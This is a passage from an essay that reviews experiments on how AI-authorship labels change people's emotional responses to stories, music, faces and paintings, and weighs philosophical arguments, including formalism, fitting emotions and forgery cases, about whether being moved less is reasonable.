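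After rating the story, about 36 per cent of readers told Abel and Johnson that they would pay more for a human's story. Most of them thought human writing was more meaningful, and nearly two-thirds cared about writers' livelihoods, which is a reason to mark down an AI's story even if it is moving. Among these readers, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but barely changed how much they offered to pay. They spent slightly less time reading the AI-labelled story (0.2 standard deviations), but with only about 240 people, that could be chance. Since the question about preference came after the rating, some who saw the AI label may have said they preferred human writing because they had just disliked this story, which would exaggerate the gap in ratings.

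Even a precise measure of money or time would be an imperfect sign of being moved. People will pay to find out who the murderer is in a thriller they think is bad, while someone who cries at the end of the tide-table story has already read the ending and has no reason to pay for it. A reader can spend a long time on a story because she is absorbed or because she is looking for signs that AI wrote it. Abel and Johnson's readers also made their offers halfway through, when they were already curious, so the results don't show how many people would refuse to start an AI's story. They made the offers privately, so they couldn't use them to show anyone that they support human writers.

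Two smaller results suggest that the label did affect the reading itself. Readers who saw it were less likely to remember who had said a particular line (roughly 79 per cent, compared with 86), so they may have read less attentively, despite spending about as long on the page. They were also more likely to expect the professor to use AI for his own writing and be happier with the result. Neither result measures emotion, but readers who follow a story less closely and expect different things to happen in it are having a somewhat different experience of it.

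### Reports of emotion

Agudo, Arrese and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, asked people directly how much emotion a work had aroused in them. In their first experiment, 249 people recruited through WhatsApp groups in Spain watched a video of an AI improvising on the piano while painting. The researchers told half that the performer was an AI and the other half that it was a pair of human artists. On a scale from 0 to 10, reported emotion averaged 3.17 for the supposed AI and 4.09 for the supposed humans.

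The question's wording may have contributed to that difference. It began "Now that you have seen the video of this Artificial Intelligence" for one group and referred to "these artists" for the other, reminding people of the label just before they answered.

In the second experiment, Agudo and colleagues played a piece of AI music to 250 people and added a longer questionnaire about emotions such as awe and fascination. The table shows, in d values, how far each rating fell when the music was labeled as AI-made.

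| Rating | Music and painting | Music only |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, one question | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Emotion, eight questions | not measured | 0.22 |
| Artist's sensitivity | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Quality of the work | not measured | 0.55 |

The fall in the artist's perceived sensitivity was about the same both times, but the fall in emotion was roughly half as large the second time and could have been due to chance. Agudo and colleagues count the result for the eight questions as reliable, but they used a one-sided test, which halves the p-value. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.09.

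The researchers then reversed what they had told participants, so people who had believed the artist was human now heard it was an AI, and vice versa. The first group rated the artist's sensitivity much lower than before (d = 0.65), but neither group reliably changed its rating of the emotion the music had aroused. If people had been adjusting their reported feelings to match their view of AI, or to please the researchers, those ratings would be expected to change too. Some may have wanted to look consistent, though that didn't stop them from changing their ratings of the artist. This is a reason to take the reports of emotion at face value, including the lower ones in the first experiment.

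People who give a work a lower score may still feel something. In *Does an emotional connection to art really require a human artist?* (Demmer, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023), 48 people looked at abstract black-and-white pictures after they were told that a computer or a human had made each one. The label was true half the time. Viewers almost always reported some emotion, whichever maker they had been told about. The computer's pictures came from a very simple random algorithm with no training on human art (University of Vienna, *People Experience Emotions with Computer-Generated Art*), so viewers had even less reason to suppose that anybody had felt something than they would with a language model. But the researchers asked viewers which emotions they had felt, which invites people to come up with one.

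Viewers also reported stronger emotions when a human had actually made the picture, even if they thought a computer had, so they must have been responding to something in the picture itself. Human work doesn't always have this advantage. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* (2024), people felt more positive emotion at images that an AI had actually made. That study used a modern image generator, which produces very different pictures from the random algorithm used in the earlier one.

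### What listeners' bodies do

He and Sun (2026), in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to music that AI made or supposedly made. They conclude that labels affect considered judgements, such as liking and quality, more consistently than immediate emotional or bodily responses. For example, *AI composer bias* (2023) reports that listeners like music less when they think an AI composed it, but He and Sun note that the effects on valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is) were less consistent. Ansani and colleagues played 120 people the same piano recordings, attributed to either a human or an AI pianist. Listeners gave lower ratings for liking, quality and valence when the pianist was supposedly an AI, but arousal hardly differed.

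Chia and colleagues found the opposite pattern with pop music. They played eight AI-generated songs to 64 listeners, who reported more positive emotion when the songs were labeled as AI-generated but gave similar ratings on most other questions. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music* cautions that the listeners were a small group of students in Singapore.

He and Sun's conclusion about bodily responses rests on little evidence. Only two of the 18 studies in their review measured bodily responses, and only one of those varied the label. In that study, according to He and Sun, Dunham, van Kleef and Stamkou (2025) told people that the same music came from either an AI or a human. Those who believed an AI had made it reported less intense emotion and showed less activity in the parasympathetic nervous system, which calms the body and slows the heart.

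People can't easily fake that change, but it may not show that they were less moved. Dunham and colleagues took it as a sign that listeners felt threatened. A listener who is on edge because the label says a machine composed the music has a real feeling, but it may have little to do with whether the music is sad.

The other study, *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media* (Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, 2025), showed 88 people 14 short video clips in spring 2024, with either human film music or soundtracks from the music generator Stable Audio. Viewers' pupils were wider with the AI soundtracks, which they found more arousing but no more or less pleasant. The groups heard different music, so the study doesn't test the effect of labeling music as AI-made. Pupils also widen when something is new or takes effort to follow, and viewers found the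 AI music less familiar. At most, the study shows that music can have a physical effect without a human composer.

*Eyes can tell* (2023), an eye-tracking study, found the opposite split from Abel and Johnson's. People had 20 seconds to look at each painting and then guessed whether a human or AI had made it. They looked 331 milliseconds longer at the paintings they took to be human-made, but rated them about the same as the ones they took to be AI-made. The difference is less than 2 per cent of the viewing time, and since the paintings were unlabelled, looking longer at a painting may have led people to guess that it was human-made, rather than the guess leading them to look longer.

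### Smiles that people think are fake

The best evidence that a label can change an emotional response as it happens comes from a study of faces. In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023) used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 30 people looking at photographs. The word "REAL" or "FAKE" appeared at least a second before each face. Participants believed the faces labelled "FAKE" were AI-generated, but every photograph showed a real person.

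A smile normally produces a different brain response from a neutral face within a fraction of a second. Eiserbeck and colleagues found this difference for smiles marked as real, both in early visual signals, starting about a tenth of a second after the face appeared, and in a slightly later signal linked to reflexive emotion. They found none of these differences for smiles marked as fake, which people also rated as less positive. It seems unlikely that anyone could suppress a response that fast to please an experimenter. Angry faces produced the usual response under both labels, so people had not simply stopped paying attention to faces marked as fake.

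Mitrevska and colleagues showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces, labelled correctly, incorrectly or not at all. The labels drew attention, and false ones seemed to make people re-evaluate the face, but a later brain signal that tracks emotional engagement stayed the same in every condition. They didn't measure the early signals that had changed in Eiserbeck and colleagues' experiment, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

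Neither result applies straightforwardly to fiction. If a smiling face is fake, nobody is happy to see you, and the smile loses its point. That is closer to the post on the bereavement forum than to a short story, because readers never thought the story's narrator was real. Anger may keep its effect despite the label because it is safer to react to a threat before checking whether it is real. If so, the label might weaken a tender story more than a frightening one, though Raj and colleagues found only weak and inconsistent signs that emotional tone matters.

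### Quick reactions and second thoughts

If an AI label mainly affects the verdict, it should matter less to people who have no time to reach one. *Where does the bias begin?* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 126 students and 30 AI-generated paintings, each labelled as human-made for some students and AI-made for others. One group saw each painting for half a second while holding a four-digit number in mind, then had 2.5 seconds to rate how much they liked it. The other group looked at each painting for at least five seconds and was told to think about its intended meaning before rating it.

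| Group | Human label | AI label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second, memorising a number | 5.39 | 5.27 | 0.11 |
| At least five seconds, reflecting | 5.24 | 4.79 | 0.45 |

The label's effect was about four times as large among the students who reflected. They were harsher in general, but most of the extra harshness was directed at the paintings with an AI label. (The differences were calculated from unrounded averages.)

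This supports the idea that much of the penalty comes from thinking about the work. But asking people to consider a painting's intended meaning is close to telling them to mark down a painting that nobody intended. The hurried students also had to remember a number, so they may have forgotten the label. Wang and colleagues measured liking, which differs from being moved even when people judge quickly.

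In a further experiment, some viewers saw a short caption suggesting what each painting might evoke, such as stillness or longing in a snowy forest. The same captions appeared under both labels, and they narrowed the gap in liking. They seemed to help by making the paintings more interesting rather than more immediately pleasant. This suggests that reflection does more than give people time to remember that they disapprove of AI, since a caption about a painting's mood shouldn't have much effect on that disapproval. Some viewers had apparently been looking for a meaning and giving up, as people did in 1991 with sentences from a random program.

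Reading a story takes minutes, so readers have time both to feel something and to form a judgment. A reader could be moved by a detail in the second sentence and reconsider by the end. A single rating at the end would record only her final response.

### Noticing the label and minding it

Festor and colleagues found that many people never take in the label, as did Todasco and Cesare. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by making students click a button that matched the label before each painting appeared. Eiserbeck and colleagues periodically stopped participants to ask whether the last face had been real or fake.

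Such checks make demand effects more likely, however. Somebody who has clicked "AI" 15 times can probably guess what the experiment is about. When Festor and colleagues put the label on every page, it began to lower ratings reliably, perhaps because more people noticed it or because they could now tell that it was supposed to matter. A study could separate these explanations by telling some readers that the researchers expect the AI label to reduce emotion and others that they expect no difference. If both groups answered alike, demand effects would probably not explain much.

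People's existing views of AI also affect how they respond to the label. Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) found in *Defending humankind* that people felt less awe at the same artwork when it had an AI label, especially if they believed only humans can be creative. He and Sun report that Dunham and colleagues' listeners differed in the same way. In Agudo and colleagues' second experiment, people who accepted that AI can be creative reported more emotion (r = 0.27). However, they gave their views after hearing the music, which may have changed those views.

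Believing that AI made a work can change what people feel as well as what they say they feel, so those who mind most may not only be expressing a principle. Someone convinced that a machine has nothing to say about grief may really be unmoved by the tide tables. For stories, physical recordings could help show whether the feeling itself changes. They are practical to make, since Thissen, Schlotz and colleagues (2022), in *At the heart of optimal reading experiences*, recorded the heart activity of 84 people in a study of fiction reading. It would be fairly simple to repeat that study with a human byline for half the readers and an AI byline for the rest. The experiment would also need a dull text for comparison, because researchers can't tell from a change in heart rate which emotion someone is having.

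### Long books and lasting memories

Nearly all of this evidence comes from works that take a few seconds or minutes to take in. Abel and Johnson's story was under a thousand words. In music, He and Sun found that most studies play short excerpts once, so nobody knows whether people grow attached to a song they believe an AI wrote. Attachment usually takes time. When people replay the song from their wedding or reread the novel that helped them through a bad year, they are moved partly by their own history with it.

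The AI label could matter less in a long work. A reader 200 pages into a novel may not have thought about the byline for days, and by then she has her own reasons to care about the characters. But a novel also gives her time between chapters to wonder whether anyone meant what it says, and the students in Wang and colleagues' study judged AI-labelled paintings more harshly when they stopped to think. Years later, she might remember the story but not who wrote it, or remember mainly that she once cried at something a chatbot made. To find out, researchers would have to give people a whole book, wait some months, and then ask what they remember feeling before asking whether they remember the author.

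## Whether it is reasonable to be moved less

A reader who is less moved by the tide-table story once she thinks an AI wrote it may be making a mistake. The 49 words are the same under either byline. If she cried when she thought Helen Marsh wrote them, the words made her cry, and she has since learned nothing new about the words themselves. On this argument, her weaker reaction is a bias, like enjoying a wine less after hearing that it was cheap.

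### Judging only the words

The argument comes from formalism, which Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, describes as the view that a picture's aesthetic value depends only on how it looks. On this view, who painted it and when may interest historians but can't make it better or worse. The English critic Clive Bell defended a version of formalism in his 1914 book *Art*. He thought that paintings move people through "significant form", the way they combine lines and colours, and that viewers need to bring "nothing from life" to appreciate them. Beardsley, who wrote *The Intentional Fallacy* with Wimsatt, similarly thought critics should judge a poem by features such as its unity and complexity, not by how it came to exist.

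A formalist can therefore accuse the reader of the genetic fallacy, which is judging something by its origin when the origin is irrelevant. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing and picturing a snake with its tail in its mouth. A chemist who rejected the structure because of how he thought of it would commit the fallacy, because the evidence for the structure doesn't depend on the dream.

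The charge that readers are being unreasonable is convincing when they are judging craft. A byline can't change whether a story is coherent, yet Raj and colleagues' readers rated stories as less coherent when they were labelled as AI-written. It may be sensible to expect less of an AI's story before reading it, and a hurried reader may keep relying on that expectation. But someone who has read three sentences carefully can tell whether they fit together without knowing who wrote them.

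Formalism does much less to defend her tears. Bell thought good art causes a special aesthetic emotion, and that people who use paintings to stir up the ordinary emotions of life miss the point. He dismissed *The Doctor*, Luke Fildes's popular picture of a physician watching over a sick child, as sentimental, and he might well have said the same of a story about a dead father's tide tables. Beardsley also didn't want critics to judge a poem by the feelings it causes. Both men would tell the reader to ignore the byline when judging how good the story is, but neither gives her a reason to keep feeling sad about it.

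Even Bell thought that a thing's origin could matter to the emotion it causes. He noticed that most people feel differently about a butterfly and a cathedral, and he tentatively suggested that things people make are so moving because they express their makers' feelings.

### What a feeling is about

A text message saying "I'm home safe" is a relief when it comes from your daughter but not when it comes from a wrong number, because the relief is about her. The reader of the tide-table story can answer the charge of bias in the same way. The words made her cry partly because of what she believed about them, including who wrote them.

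Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object has the features the emotion presents it as having. Fear of a dog is fitting if the dog is dangerous, and envy is fitting if a rival has something good that you lack. The strength of the emotion matters too, so a small, bad-tempered dog may merit caution but not terror.

In a paper from 2000, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against confusing an emotion's fit with moral approval of it. A review of their later book *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a racist joke. Amusement can fit the joke because it is funny, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. D'Arms and Jacobson use the term "moralistic fallacy" for concluding that a joke isn't funny because it would be wrong to laugh. Yao challenges such a sharp separation between fit and morality.

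Readers can commit this fallacy about AI. Concern for writers' livelihoods may be a good reason not to buy an AI's story, but it doesn't show that the story isn't sad.

Someone reading the tide-table story may have several feelings about different things. She may be sad for the narrator, whom she takes to be fictional under either byline, or sad about her own father. Neither feeling is about the author, so both are just as reasonable if she learns that an AI wrote the story. But she may also feel sorry for Helen Marsh, who she guesses has lost somebody, or admire her for saying so little. She may feel less alone because another person has evidently felt what she feels. If an AI wrote the story, there may be no such person for these last three feelings to be about.

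It can therefore be reasonable for her to be moved less, to the extent that her feelings were about an author, but it would be odd for her to conclude that she should feel nothing. A single rating from 1 to 7 combines all these feelings, so the label experiments can't show how much of the drop is reasonable.

Some praise for a work also depends on its having a maker. Dutton discusses the philosopher John Dewey's example of an object that people enjoy as a primitive artefact and then learn is a natural product. Dutton says they can still call it jagged or perhaps even graceful, but no longer "economical" or "witty". By the same test, an AI's tide-table story could be sad and vivid, but "tender" is harder to justify if nobody felt tenderness.

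However, an AI's sentences aren't much like driftwood, because the model learned from human writing, in which people often show tenderness by understating it. Readers who find the last line tender are reading it correctly, and would be mistaken only if they concluded that the model had felt tender.

### Forgeries and originals

Long before AI could write, philosophers argued about whether a work's origin matters, mostly when discussing forged paintings. In 1937 the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* as a Vermeer, and one leading expert called it Vermeer's masterpiece. It was a forgery by Han van Meegeren, who confessed only after the Second World War, when the Dutch authorities accused him of selling a national treasure to Hermann Göring.

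Van Meegeren's picture looked the same after he confessed to forging it as it had before. Arthur Koestler thought that people who prefer an original to an equally good forgery are confused or snobbish. Alfred Lessing agreed that forgery makes no difference to a picture's aesthetic value, but he faulted the picture for lacking originality, since van Meegeren was painting in a style already three centuries old.

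Nelson Goodman argued in 1968 that knowing which of two pictures is the fake makes an aesthetic difference even to someone who can't yet tell them apart, because it gives her a reason to look harder and learn to see the difference. This happened with van Meegeren's forgeries, and Irvin notes that critics now routinely point out their flaccid hands and inconsistent light. But Goodman didn't claim that a fake must be worse, and his argument doesn't carry over to experiments that change only the label, because no amount of rereading could reveal a difference between two copies of the same 49 words.

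Jorge Luis Borges imagined a closer parallel in his 1939 story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*". Menard, a modern French writer, produces passages that match Cervantes's novel word for word, without copying them. The narrator finds the style natural in Cervantes, who was writing the Spanish of his day, and affected in Menard. Borges was at least partly joking, but whether a phrase is old-fashioned, daring or a cliché does depend on who wrote it and when, so readers can't always judge even the style of a text from its words alone.

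*Art and authenticity* (2012), by George Newman and Paul Bloom, reports five experiments on why people value original artworks more than duplicates. In one, which Jarrett (2012) describes in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. People who were told that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence gave the paintings similar values, but those who were told that one artist had copied the other put an especially low value on the copy and an especially high one on the original.

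In another of the experiments, 256 people read about either a sculptor or a furniture maker. They valued a bronze sculpture much more if the sculptor had worked on it by hand than if machinery had done much of the work. Handwork made far less difference to how they valued furniture. Newman and Bloom think people value the original act of creation, and also feel that objects take on something of the artist who touches them.

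The second idea can't explain much about printed stories, since Helen Marsh has never touched the reader's copy, but the first might. People who heard that the two pictures matched by coincidence didn't mark either of them down, so readers may object to an AI's story mainly if they think of it as a kind of copying. But these participants were estimating prices, which depend on what other people would pay, and they could do that without being moved by either picture.

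The experiments also can't show that people are right to prefer originals. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* found that Americans and Indians differed in how much an object's authenticity affected the value they put on it. If any reasonable person would prefer originals, one might expect cultures to differ less, though people in one culture could be noticing something that people in another overlook.

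### Whose feelings are in an AI's story

Several positions lie between calling the drop in emotional response a bias and calling it fully justified. One is that readers supply much of a story's meaning themselves. A woman whose father has died brings most of the grief to a story about loss, so she loses little if the story has no author. This argument is weaker for a reader who has never lost anyone, because she depends on the writer to show her what grief is like and cares whether the writer knows.

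Another position is that the feeling in an AI's story comes from the real people whose memoirs and forum posts the model learned from. Bianchi and colleagues point out that human artists also recombine what they have learned from experience and culture.

The familiar version of an old ballad often has no single author, because generations of singers changed the words, and nobody thinks listeners are foolish to be moved by it. But listeners know that each singer understood the song and chose to pass it on. Nobody can say whose writing went into the tide-table story, or whether any of those people kept something in a glovebox. The story may give a reader good reason to feel for bereaved people in general, but it doesn't connect her to any one of them.

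A third position is that AI authorship is harmless and only deception is wrong. Van Meegeren, for example, could have sold the same pictures honestly as imitations. This position fits some recent literary disputes. Kill Your Darlings' *Writing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* mentions both the publisher Hachette's withdrawal of the novel *Shy Girl* and allegations that a regional winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize had used AI without saying so.

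Deception can't explain the whole disclosure penalty, because ratings fall even when the label says an AI made the work. Dolese suggests that AI art makes people angry because it violates their expectations about human authorship. Anger is appropriate when someone has done something wrong. If the label was honest, a reader who is angry about an AI's story needs another reason for that anger, such as a company having trained the model on books without permission.

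### The grief story OpenAI published

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a story by an unreleased model on X, along with his prompt for a "metafictional literary short story about AI and grief". (Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to being invented.) The narrator is an AI. A woman called Mila, who has lost a man called Kai, gives it his messages so that it can answer in his voice. Her visits become rarer and then stop. The narrator keeps admitting that Mila and Kai never existed, and asks, "My missing is mimicry. Does that diminish yours?"

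Altman said openly that an AI had written the story, so deception can't account for anyone's reaction. Some writers were moved anyway. The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing* quotes the novelist Jeanette Winterson, who found the story "beautiful and moving" and thought machines don't feel but can be "taught what feeling feels like". Holloway, a news editor for a writers' association, found it moving in the same way as Milan Kundera's novels. According to The Express Tribune's *Will AI conquer literature?* (2025), Kamila Shamsie said that by the third sentence she had stopped checking how well an AI could imitate a writer and was just enjoying the story.

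These readers show that people can be moved by a story they know an AI wrote, but none of them read it under a human name, so we can't tell whether the byline affected their response. The novelty of AI authorship may also have made them more receptive. *MFA vs. LLM*, an essay by a fiction critic, suggests that admirers may have loved the idea of loving an AI's story more than the story itself.

Most of the complaints were about the writing. The novelist Tracy Chevalier called the story "navel gazing", and David Baddiel thought it clever but said much of it was sound without sense. On the podcast Project Narrative (2025), the narrative theorists Jim Phelan and Stefan Iversen agreed that the characters were too thin to care about and that the story dealt poorly with grief. Phelan was unimpressed by the character Kai, who always plants his marigolds too early, loses them to the frost, and says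 some things don't mind the cold. Critics could have made all these complaints without knowing who wrote the story.

The novelist Nick Harkaway objected instead to what the author is. He said that having a relationship with this apparent consciousness would be "like a bird falling in love with its reflection in a window", when there is only an empty room behind the glass.

A work's origin can affect one judgement of it and not another. Iversen's favourite phrase was the narrator's description of itself as "a democracy of ghosts", which he thought was an inventive way to describe a language model. The phrase turned out to come from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin*, so the model deserves no credit for inventing it, but the phrase is still a good description.

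Shamsie also said that if a student had handed in the story, she would have felt excited about the writer. That excitement would be about a person with a career ahead of them, so it wouldn't fit an AI in the same way. Besides enjoying the story, she worried about her own livelihood, a reaction that fits an AI's story much better than a student's.

The AI byline may even have helped this story. If Altman had later revealed that a person wrote it, "My missing is mimicry" would no longer look like a confession, and some admirers might have liked it less. Researchers could test this by giving readers the story under both bylines.

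### If AI systems can feel

Harkaway's empty room assumes that AI systems feel nothing, and philosophers disagree about that. *AI and Art I* (2025) says an AI could make art by Tolstoy's definition if it had feelings. The essay finds too little evidence that current systems do, but adds that this could change. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that if one leading theory of consciousness is right, some AI agents built on language models might be easy to make conscious, if they aren't already.

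The narrator's claim that it only mimics missing someone isn't good evidence about whether the model feels anything. Altman had asked for a story about AI and grief, and the model had presumably learned from plenty of fiction in which machines regret that they can't feel. It could just as easily have written a passionate declaration of love, and that wouldn't have been good evidence either.

Even an AI with feelings would never have had a father who kept tide tables in his car. If it felt something while writing the story, readers might have a reason to care about that feeling, which could weaken Harkaway's objection. But they would still have no bereaved author to feel sorry for.

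### Four kinds of book

In *AI-aesthetics and the artificial author*, Arielli asks whether readers should change their judgement of a novel that deeply moved them when they discover that an AI wrote it. The answer may differ for a memoir. The table applies each position to four books and shows what it implies about readers' feelings.

| Position | AI novel | Invented AI memoir sold as true | True memoir that AI polished | AI composite of real testimonies |
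|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the words matter | No reason to be moved less | No reason to be moved less | No reason to be moved less | No reason to be moved less |
| Feelings should fit their objects | Pity for the characters is unaffected, but feelings about an author may not fit | Pity for the narrator has no real object | Pity fits, but admiration for the prose may not | Pity fits several people, not one narrator |
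| Readers supply much of the meaning | Little changes | Readers' own grief still fits | Little changes | Little changes |
| The feeling comes from real people | It comes from many unknown writers | It comes from many unknown writers, none of whom is the narrator | It comes mainly from the memoir's subject | It comes from people whom readers may be able to trace |
| Only deception is wrong | Nothing is wrong if the cover is honest | Readers have a serious complaint | It depends on what the AI changed and what readers were told | Nothing is wrong if the book explains how it was made |

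Readers of the novel never thought its characters were real, so learning that AI wrote it gives them little reason to stop caring about those characters. They may lose the sense that an author understood them, which can be a real loss after 400 pages, and it seems unfair to call their disappointment a bias. But that disappointment gives them no reason to decide that the plot was dull.

The invented memoir is the hardest case for formalists. They can say it is just as well written, but people also read memoirs to find out what happened to someone. If the narrator says the second year of grief was worse than the first, readers may take this as evidence of what grief is like. Once they know an AI made it up, they have much less reason to believe it. It might still be accurate, because many widows may have written the same thing, but readers can't tell that from the book. A human author who invented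 the memoir would mislead them in much the same way, so most of the fault lies in the deception.

Whether it is reasonable to be moved less by the polished memoir depends largely on what the AI changed. Suppose a widow writes "I didn't cry at the funeral" and the AI changes it to "I was too numb to cry." The new sentence claims a feeling that she may not have had. Readers would still be right to sympathise with her loss, but perhaps not with her numbness. If she reads the change and recognises what she felt, as people sometimes do with a good editor's suggestion, the sentence is true and arguably hers.

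Whether polishing with AI deceives anyone also depends on the rules. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that the Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival's story contest forbids entrants to use language models even for editing. An entrant who secretly had an AI tidy her sentences would deceive the judges, but a memoirist could use the same help without deceiving anyone if she mentioned it in her preface.

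The composite resembles the stories that Claude made from residents' comments about school zones. Real people had the experiences, but combining those experiences in one narrator can make readers feel too much pity. One parent's son might spend three hours a day on the bus, another's might have no friends at his new school, and a third parent might have lost her job because of the school run. A single narrator with all three troubles seems to deserve more pity than any of the real parents, even if every detail is true. Telling readers that the narrator stands for three people would help them correct for this.

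### Tears shed before the reader knew

A man who hands his wallet to a robber with a toy gun is afraid of something harmless. His fear doesn't fit its object, but it is reasonable because he has good evidence that the gun is real. Similarly, someone who cries over a memoir and learns a week later that it was invented was wrong about the facts, but her response was reasonable.

Someone who cried over a novel before learning that AI wrote it may not have been wrong about anything important. She already knew that the character who died was fictional. Only her feelings about the author rested on a mistake.

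She can't undo her tears in either case, but she can decide how to regard them now. The reader of the false memoir has good reason to stop pitying its narrator, and perhaps to be angry with the publisher. But if she was also crying about her own father, she has no reason to disown that. And if the book led her to call her brother for the first time in a year, she was still right to call him.
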